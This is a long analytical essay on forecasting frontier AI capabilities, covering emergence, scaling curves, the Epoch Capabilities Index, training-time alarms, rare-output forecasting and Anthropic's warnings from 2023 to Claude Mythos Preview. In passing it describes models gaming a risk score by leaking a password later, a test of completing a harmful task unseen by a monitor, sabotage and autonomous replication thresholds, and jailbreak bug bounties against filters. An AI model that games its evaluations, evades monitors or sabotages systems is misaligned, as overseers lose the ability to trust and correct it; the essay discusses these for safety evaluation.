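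Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that requiring an exact match could hide gradual improvement, and found that on six of their emergent tasks the loss was already falling in small models that still scored near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because sudden jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there are no long answers to match. The falling loss also didn't help them predict the scale at which a score would rise sharply.

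Later experiments support a position between the two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by loss instead of size. Among models with the same data and architecture, those with equal loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once loss had fallen below a certain level, even with continuous measures. If a forecaster's small models are all above that level, their results show no trend to extend.

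Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Where this happens, even a developer who knows the exact size and data of a run can at best forecast the probability that the ability will appear.

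So the choice of measure explains many sudden jumps but not all of them. For safety planning, I would not put much weight on which cases count as truly emergent, because developers need to predict success on the whole task, and an attack that fails at step 19 of 20 still fails. Schaeffer's argument does give developers a reason to record partial progress, such as accuracy per step, which may show a trend while the overall score is still zero.

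Researchers have since tried to avoid assuming any particular curve, because scores on some tasks improve steadily while others level off or get worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small neural network on the training histories of open models to predict how scores will develop. Its predictions for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. These are good results, but the tasks were ordinary benchmarks, and the predictions relied on earlier scores from the same training run.

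### Forecasting through an index

Another approach is to predict a model's general capability from its compute or release date, and then use that to predict its score on a particular benchmark. This works because benchmark scores tend to rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an influential version that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed in 2024. They took the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to compress them into three numbers per model. These numbers predicted benchmark scores better than compute or parameter counts did.

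*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Two predicted the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure, either the first principal component (PC-1) or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The step to the intermediate measure used a straight line, and the step to a benchmark score used an S-shaped curve, since scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

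The team tested the methods on 38 existing models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, averaged over six benchmarks. An error of 0.10 is ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
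|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method used a model's release date to forecast its capabilities. The date doesn't directly affect what a model can do, but Pimpale and colleagues suggest that it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as larger training runs. The method is convenient for outsiders, who rarely know how much compute a frontier model used. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether its next model will break the trend, because it gives the same forecast for any two models released on the same day.

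The team then used the Elo-based method, for which there was plenty of public data, to forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026. The forecasts covered SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The "simple" forecasts assume basic tools and little elicitation, while the "best" forecasts assume the strongest publicly known set-ups.

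| Benchmark | Simple, January 2026 | Best, January 2026 | When the best reach 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

By January 2026, Anthropic had reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the "best" forecast and within the method's usual error. The forecast may have been too high because its curve assumed a maximum of 100%, when faulty questions can keep scores on a benchmark lower. On Cybench, Anthropic had reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten points above the forecast. But that model had ten attempts at each challenge. Its score on a single attempt would have been lower, so the forecast may have been off by less than ten points.

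This is a decent result for a forecast made eleven months ahead. The back-tests had given little reason to expect it, since some covered periods as short as two months and none involved agents. Pimpale and colleagues were much less certain about RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Their central estimate was that agents would match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A company would struggle to schedule its safeguards around a range of almost eight years.

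### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Elo ratings depend on what users happen to like, and a fixed set of benchmarks stops being informative once models reach saturation. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors are employees there. The core is one equation:

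$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α<sub>b</sub>* determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

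Capability and difficulty aren't observed directly, so a computer estimates them from benchmark scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

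The equation alone does not determine the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. The researchers solved this by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

Under this equation, steady progress on the index makes a benchmark score rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. At that rate, the top score on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2 would go from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in successive years. A model that arrived half a year ahead of the trend would score 63% where the forecast was 50%, but only 94% where the forecast was 90%.

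When nearly all models score close to zero on a new and very hard benchmark, their scores give little information about how far it exceeds their abilities. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. A forecaster using these estimates would expect models to succeed later than they actually do.

Using the index also means assuming that a single number can describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified than its index score implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test involving images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code. If so, a general index could underestimate the cyberattack abilities of models from a company that specialises in programming. A score of, say, 160 also doesn't correspond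 to any specific ability, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. An index can show that a model is ahead of the trend, which is how Anthropic used its own version for Claude Mythos Preview, but connecting that to a capability threshold requires further evidence.

### What training compute leaves out

OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 were easier to make because companies in 2023 used nearly all their compute for pre-training, and OpenAI found that post-training had no significant effect on GPT-4's exam results. A curve based on pre-training compute therefore accounted for most of what determined the model's abilities. Reinforcement learning, tools and longer computation at the time of use can now all add abilities without more pre-training compute.

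Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy on the specific steps a task needs. The gain depends on which tasks the developer chooses and how well it can grade the answers, and pre-training compute measures neither. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the upper boundary of what post-trained models achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than the average. The upper boundary is more useful to a safety team because the best-trained model will usually be the first to cross a threshold.

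Tools and scaffolding change how well a model performs after its training has finished. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with the simple set-up used by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2% with the best public set-up. Small gains at each step can produce such a difference. If a model gets each step of the 20-step task right 90% of the time, software that lets it catch and repair half of its mistakes raises its accuracy per step to 95% and its success on the whole task from 12% to 36%.

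Test-time computation, the computing a model does while answering, has a similar effect. In the simplest case, the model just tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 12% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts only help if someone can recognise the one that succeeded. This is easy for many cyberattacks, because the attacker can tell whether they got in, but much harder for a biological protocol that takes weeks in a laboratory to check. Forecasts based on training compute may therefore be especially likely to underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

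Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before this shift, and warned that progress could be faster than they predicted. A developer could try to add reinforcement learning and test-time computation to the formula, but doing so would require several past models trained in comparable ways, and the methods keep changing.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

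A developer can also look for signs inside a model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on very small language models. The ability he tested was induction, or continuing a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". Researchers already knew that a part of the network that attends to the previous token forms before induction appears. Howe used the appearance of this part as a warning that induction would follow.

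He trained 30 models that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The models acquired the ability in nearly the same order as their alarms came, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared.

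Howe then stopped changing his rule, published it, and tested it on models he had not yet trained. The rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all ten models with a wider network and less repetition in their training text, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. He also trained six models that could not learn induction because their text contained no repetition, and none set off the alarm.

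Howe next tried to break the rule, and succeeded. In a language where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign in the model's behaviour. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) also upset the timing, making the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. Across 80 models, though, the alarm came at a fairly constant point, about 84% of the way to the ability. Howe turned this into a new rule, which he fixed before testing it on five models with a new learning rate. All five were within the predicted range, although a rule that is right only 55% of the time would also get all five right about once in twenty tries.

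Howe says these results don't show that the method would work on frontier models. They cover one simple ability in two-layer networks, and the method depends on knowing which component forms first. Nobody has identified such a precursor for planning a cyberattack or guiding someone through laboratory work. Large developers also train one model at a time, so they don't have a set of 30 to calibrate an alarm. Nor do they have comparable models that lack the ability, which they would need to count false alarms.

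The warning would also be short. If the same fraction held for a frontier model that acquired an ability on day 90 of training, the warning would come around day 76, about two weeks before the ability appeared. That is enough time to pause a run or schedule extra tests, but not to build safeguards.

### Predicting rare outputs

Even after a model is finished, its tests may be too small to show what it will do in use. A developer might test a few thousand prompts, while users send billions. If one prompt in a million gets the model to give dangerous instructions, the tests will probably miss a problem that users will encounter.

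Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this risk in advance. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. They start from the fact that a model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails today may work on another try. For each test prompt, they measure the probability *p* that the model produces the harmful output, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score:

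$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is among the test prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst prompt's score in a much larger set of prompts.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing the harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ (the numbers are invented). Using ten times more prompts has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. A straight line on this scale means that every further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again. The exponent becomes −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should produce the harmful output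 about 1.7% of the time, a far higher rate than for any of the test prompts.

The team tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In their main example, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

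These results depend on the test prompts resembling what users will send. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of prompts from the same source and did not include attackers who adapt to the model's replies. For most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same content.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real conversations. Using 85,601 user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and the method underestimated the risk for all eleven. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the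 forecast. At the upper end, a predicted risk of one in 10,000 would mean a true risk of about one in 40. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

These forecasts used only 44 test prompts each, far fewer than the 900 in the earlier example, and an offensive first word is very different from weapon instructions. But Schwarzer and Niekum's mathematical explanation of why the method can fail applies more widely. If a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest and the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random set of 44 prompts would contain no such attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. No method of fitting the line can fix this if the ordinary prompts carry no information about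 the rare ones.

They propose fine-tuning the model so that the forecast from a small test set matches the worst results in a large one. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password. Gentler fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

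## What did Anthropic predict for its models up to Claude Opus 4.6?

Anthropic published many warnings about its coming models in these years, but very few numerical predictions. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the warnings were mostly about the models' ability to help people make biological weapons and to do the work of AI researchers.

### Two to three years from July 2023

On July 25, 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy, its chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee about a six-month study with biosecurity experts (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). The study looked at steps in causing biological harm that require specialized expertise and that nobody can learn from Google or textbooks. The AI systems of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems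 he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that they would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put safeguards in place.

He based this on the pace of progress. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, these multiply to between 5.7-fold and 20-fold growth a year, which comes to 32-fold over two years at the slow rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the fast rate. The high figure is 250 times the low one, and he gave the senators no method for using that growth to predict when models could fill in the missing steps in biology.

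Even so, Amodei's timing was close. In May 2025, two months before his window opened, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would significantly help novices make such weapons. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had met or passed the alarm levels on all but one of the company's tests for that ability. His stronger claim, about "all the missing pieces", had less support. That same month, with five months left in his window, biologists with PhDs who used Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus still made serious errors.

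The testimony would also have been hard to prove wrong. Amodei predicted only a risk, and only if there were no safeguards. Anthropic then built safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not show that he was wrong.

### The Claude 3 probabilities

The clearest numbers come from Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, its top model in early 2024. A reader quoted them in the comments on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* (2024), the company's post on the forum LessWrong. Staff informally estimated that, with three more months of elicitation and no further pre-training, the model had a 30% chance of passing the "Yellow Line" for autonomous replication (copying itself and surviving without human help), a 30% chance of passing at least one Yellow Line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a 5% chance of passing the Yellow Line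 for cyberattack.

The Yellow Lines were the alarm levels in Anthropic's safety buffer. If a model passed one, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had either stronger safeguards or new tests showing that the model was still below the dangerous level. If the three alarms were independent, the chance of at least one within three months was 53%. They probably weren't independent, since better elicitation tends to improve results in every area, but even if they were strongly correlated, the chance was at least 30%. Anthropic's staff therefore thought an alarm quite likely.

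These forecasts would be hard to score after three months. In the discussion, one forecaster said he had been thinking partly of tests that the company had yet to write for the next round, while others may have been thinking of the existing ones. Two people who both answered 30% may therefore have been forecasting different events. The report also warned that the Yellow Lines would probably change, and the same employee hoped to keep updating them so that they would "stay ahead of model capabilities" until safeguards were ready. If that worked, a model could improve as much as expected without ever crossing a Yellow Line.

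Another commenter asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic treated a line as crossed. The employee thought it reasonable to carry on at almost any probability, because the Yellow Lines already contained a safety margin. He added that tying a pause to the estimates would risk "some pretty nasty epistemic distortions". In other words, forecasters would have a reason to give a lower number if they knew that a high one would stop the company's work. He saw the estimates as a guide to where harder tests were needed.

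These estimates also concern a model that already existed. Anthropic wrote in the post that new abilities in each generation made future models' properties "unusually challenging" to anticipate. It hoped to be able to predict "precisely how much more capable" a next-generation model would be, but did not suggest that it already could.

### The warning before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Before May 2025, it released all its models under ASL-2. ASL-3 adds filters that block a narrow range of dangerous answers in real time, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic requires ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

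Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (February 2025) judged that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold, but said there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025) took this to mean that things looked good for now but "we are rapidly approaching the danger zone".

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants from outside Anthropic averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic put the uplift at about 2.1 times. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8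 times acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Other results were less reassuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a long virology task that it had to complete by itself. This was inconclusive, because a score below 50% would have ruled out the dangerous ability and one above 80% would have counted as evidence for it. The model also did so well on a set of questions about laboratory skills that Anthropic stopped using them as a rule-out test.

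In the uplift trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done about as well as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and the two were also close on virology questions with images and on questions about biological weapons. Extending those trends would have suggested little change, so Anthropic based its warning on more than these scores. It was presumably also considering the larger step it was planning, from a Sonnet model to a more capable Opus.

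After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic acted on its warning by deciding that its next top model would get ASL-3 protections even if nobody had yet determined that they were necessary (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start learning from their use.

On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Perrigo (2025), reporting for TIME that day, called the launch the first real test of Anthropic's policy. The results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models:

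| Test | Level of concern | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February card) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.1× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%; evidence of the ability above 80% | 69.7% (one task) | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

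Opus 4's uplift was slightly below the 2.8 threshold. The trial groups had only eight to ten people each. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group without Claude averaged 25%. If the second group had averaged 22%, the uplift would have been 2.86. Opus 4 exceeded the 80% threshold on one virology task. Outside experts who probed it reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process, and some said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. However, its score on the weapons questions had not changed, and every participant in the uplift trial still made critical errors.

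The grading changed between the two cards, which makes the table harder to interpret. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from 2.1 to 1.53 times, but the threshold stayed at 2.8. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's result in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 and crossed the threshold. The virology tasks or their scoring must have changed too, since Anthropic described Sonnet 4's results as slightly better than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

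### Did the warning come true?

Anthropic's February warning was about a model requiring the ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim in May 2025 that Opus 4 required them. When it activated the safeguards, it wrote that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" for the model, called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might go back to ASL-2 if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

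The warning was right if "require" meant that Anthropic would no longer be able to show that ASL-2 was enough. Anthropic's policy placed the burden on showing that a model was safe, and the company could show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold but could not show this for Opus 4. If "require" meant that the model had the dangerous capability, the result neither confirmed nor refuted the warning.

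"Our next model" is also ambiguous. Anthropic released two models on the same day and concluded that Sonnet 4, the direct successor to the model in the February card, did not need ASL-3. The company did not specify until the May report that it had been preparing for its "next, most advanced model".

Later models make the warning look more justified. For Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and again for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had applied ASL-3 because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities", without calling the step provisional. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 4.6 remained below the alarm level on only one ASL-3 test, which involves designing DNA fragments that get past DNA manufacturers' screening. It scored 79% and 90% on the two virology tasks. Anthropic's models seem to have come near the threshold during the year after the warning, but that doesn't settle whether Opus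 4 had crossed it.

The warning came about three months before the release. Anthropic used the time, for example, to run a bug bounty in which outside hackers tried to get past the new filters, which it had put around Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the test. Hackers and other testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found ways to fix them.

Anthropic could not have built the safeguards from nothing in the three months after the February 2025 warning. It had defined ASL-3 in September 2023, 20 months before first using it. By May 2024, about 8% of its employees were working on security or related areas, and in October 2024 it was still building the filters. The general expectation in 2023, that dangerous biological capabilities were two or three years away, therefore gave the company time to build the safeguards, and the February 2025 warning helped it decide when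 to finish and test them.

### How close were the next thresholds?

After Opus 4, Anthropic focused on the next level up. One of that level's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was for models that could completely replace a junior researcher working remotely. In May 2025, Anthropic judged Opus 4 to be well below this threshold. The model had improved a lot on some research tasks. For example, it sped up code 74-fold, compared with 16-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a newer set of tasks.

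Anthropic's policy required any model past the AI R&D-4 threshold to have ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) is a trial version of this case for Opus 4, which did not need one. The company said it expected to need this kind of evidence and argument for future models that crossed the threshold. METR and an internal team reviewed the report, as a pilot for how Anthropic might be held accountable later. Anthropic finished the report in October 2025, using evidence up to August 20.

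In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported results on the tests that had placed Opus 4 well below the threshold. Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" the scores below which the company had planned to rule out the threshold easily. Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace a junior researcher, because it would lack the judgement and coherence to work for weeks at a time. But it thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding "may not be very far away" from the threshold. In February 2026, with Opus 4.6, it changed this wording to "may be close to" the threshold, partly because an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on an automated test.

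In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic also expected, more specifically, that models would soon be able to solve all the short, well-defined tasks that human experts can, but would still be unable to automate much longer ones. Opus 4.6 fitted this pattern three months later. It exceeded most of the thresholds for short tasks, and Anthropic concluded, mainly from a staff survey and qualitative impressions, that it could not do a researcher's whole job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

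Nobody will find out how accurate "close to" was, because Anthropic dropped the junior-researcher threshold from its policy that same month. It had already made the question less important when it released Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard that AI R&D-4 required, for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. This let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". The promise is a sensible safety measure, since the work gets done whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, but it also removed Anthropic's main reason to determine when a model crossed it.

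The biology threshold above ASL-3, called CBRN-4, covers models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. In May 2025, Anthropic believed its models were "significantly far away" from it. That November, it wrote that ruling out the threshold was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like" and might soon be difficult or impossible. The May statement was true of Opus 4, but it did not mean that the threshold would stay easy to rule out for long.

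In a trial that was supposed to track this risk, PhD-level biologists wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted up to 18 critical failures, and fewer failures indicated a more dangerous model.

| Model used | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The number of failures falls with each extra day, so the trial can't separate the effect of a better model from that of more time. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the differences. It also changed the threshold for concern. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 failures would have been an important signal, and Opus 4.5 was not far above that. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it said this better represented what users would encounter in a real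 laboratory. That may well be right, but anyone who had predicted in November that the next model would reach the threshold would have meant 4.5, and Anthropic would have judged the result against 1.8.

### A capability that came early

Cyberattack is the only area in this period where Anthropic said capabilities had appeared earlier than it expected. Testing of Opus 4.6 showed signs of "capabilities we expected to appear further in the future", which earlier models had not been able to demonstrate. Anthropic did not say what these capabilities were or when it had expected them, so outsiders can't tell whether it was wrong by months or years.

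Anthropic admitted to a surprise in cyberattack capabilities, an area where its policy had no formal capability threshold. It also had no working test to measure the next model with. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the Cybench challenges when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic said that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress.

### Useful warnings, or warnings that could not fail?

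| Statement | Date | What followed | Time between | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing steps in a biological attack within 2–3 years | July 2023 | Anthropic could not rule out serious help to novices | 22 months | Models plainly unable to help by July 2026 |
| 30%, 30% and 5% chances of passing Yellow Lines | 2024 | The tests were due to change | 3-month forecast | A poor score over many such forecasts |
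| Next model may require ASL-3 | February 2025 | Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 | 3 months | A clear rule-out for Opus 4 |
| Models "significantly far away" from CBRN-4 | May 2025 | Rule-out less clear than Anthropic wanted | 6 months | A model crossing soon afterwards |
| Models with good scaffolding may be not far from AI R&D-4 | November 2025 | Anthropic dropped the threshold | 3 months | Nothing, once the threshold was gone |

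In Anthropic's favour, progress in biology went the way it predicted, and the ASL-3 safeguards were ready when Opus 4 was. The company also showed that it could decide against ASL-3, by releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day. In February 2025, it predicted that most frontier models might soon be similarly hard to assess, an outcome that also depended on other developers. Bengio and colleagues found that multiple companies did run into this problem in 2025.

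A sceptic could object that "substantial probability", "may require" and "plausible" are compatible with almost any result. If Opus 4 had scored no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic could have replied that it had predicted only a substantial probability, not a certainty. It would probably still have released the model under ASL-3, because it had decided to do so before the final tests.

Anthropic's warnings probably helped, but they are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Anthropic prepared in time, and if Opus 4 was below the threshold, the main downside was some extra computing and some harmless requests blocked by mistake. However, the record contains only one warning about a specific next model and a specific set of safeguards, and Anthropic controlled part of the outcome.

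Anthropic could easily have written a more exact warning, because the February card already contained the tests and their thresholds. If it had predicted that its next top model would exceed 2.8 in the uplift trial, it would have been wrong, because Opus 4 scored 2.53. If it had predicted a score above 80% on a long virology task, it would have been right on one of the two tasks and wrong on the other.

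## Did Anthropic foresee the jump to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and reported "a striking leap" in its benchmark scores. The company decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to partners who maintain important software. The closest thing to a public prediction about this model was a list of assumptions in Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February.

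### The assumption of gradual progress

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other dangers, sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic put this risk at "very low but not negligible", based partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from earlier that month, explains the reasoning. Many people had used Opus 4.5, sometimes for high-stakes work, without seeing signs that it was pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, so it probably had no such goals either.

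Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe, because it requires a predecessor that is "not dramatically less capable". In the Risk Report, the company therefore listed the claims its case depended on and the circumstances that would cast doubt on each. One claim was that progress is gradual, so no single release is dramatically better than the one before.

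A new model would put that claim in doubt if Anthropic trained it with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at training tasks) as the previous model, or if changes in pre-training produced gains equivalent to five times the compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a fivefold increase would take 8.4 months. Opus 4.6 had come out about three months after Opus 4.5, enough time for 1.8-fold growth at that rate. A next model that came out after a similar gap and stayed on the trend would have been well under the fivefold limit.

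Other conditions concerned the model's abilities. One was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitor noticing. Another was reasoning that improved on Opus 4.6 by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace.

Anthropic did not estimate how likely its next model was to meet any of these conditions. If the model met one, the argument in the report would no longer cover it, but that would not prove the company wrong. The list is weak evidence even of what Anthropic expected, since the company described its items as claims that "could plausibly be invalidated".

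The sabotage report contains one forecast, though it concerns models' goals rather than their capabilities. Anthropic wrote that any model it trained by its standard methods in the near future was "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. In April, the company judged that Mythos Preview had no significant goals of this kind.

### The stronger model was already in use

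Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, within days of the Risk Report. Readers in March therefore learned about Opus 4.6, which Anthropic named as its most capable model, while the company was already working with a much stronger one. METR, which reviewed the report's section on automated research, noted that neither the report nor METR's review applied to Mythos Preview.

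Anthropic had some warning of the jump. According to the company, signs early in training suggested that the model was likely to have "very strong general capabilities". Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had never done before. But the public learned of this informal forecast only in April, together with the results. Anthropic did not say how large a jump it had expected or when it made the forecast, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had months of warning or a couple of weeks.

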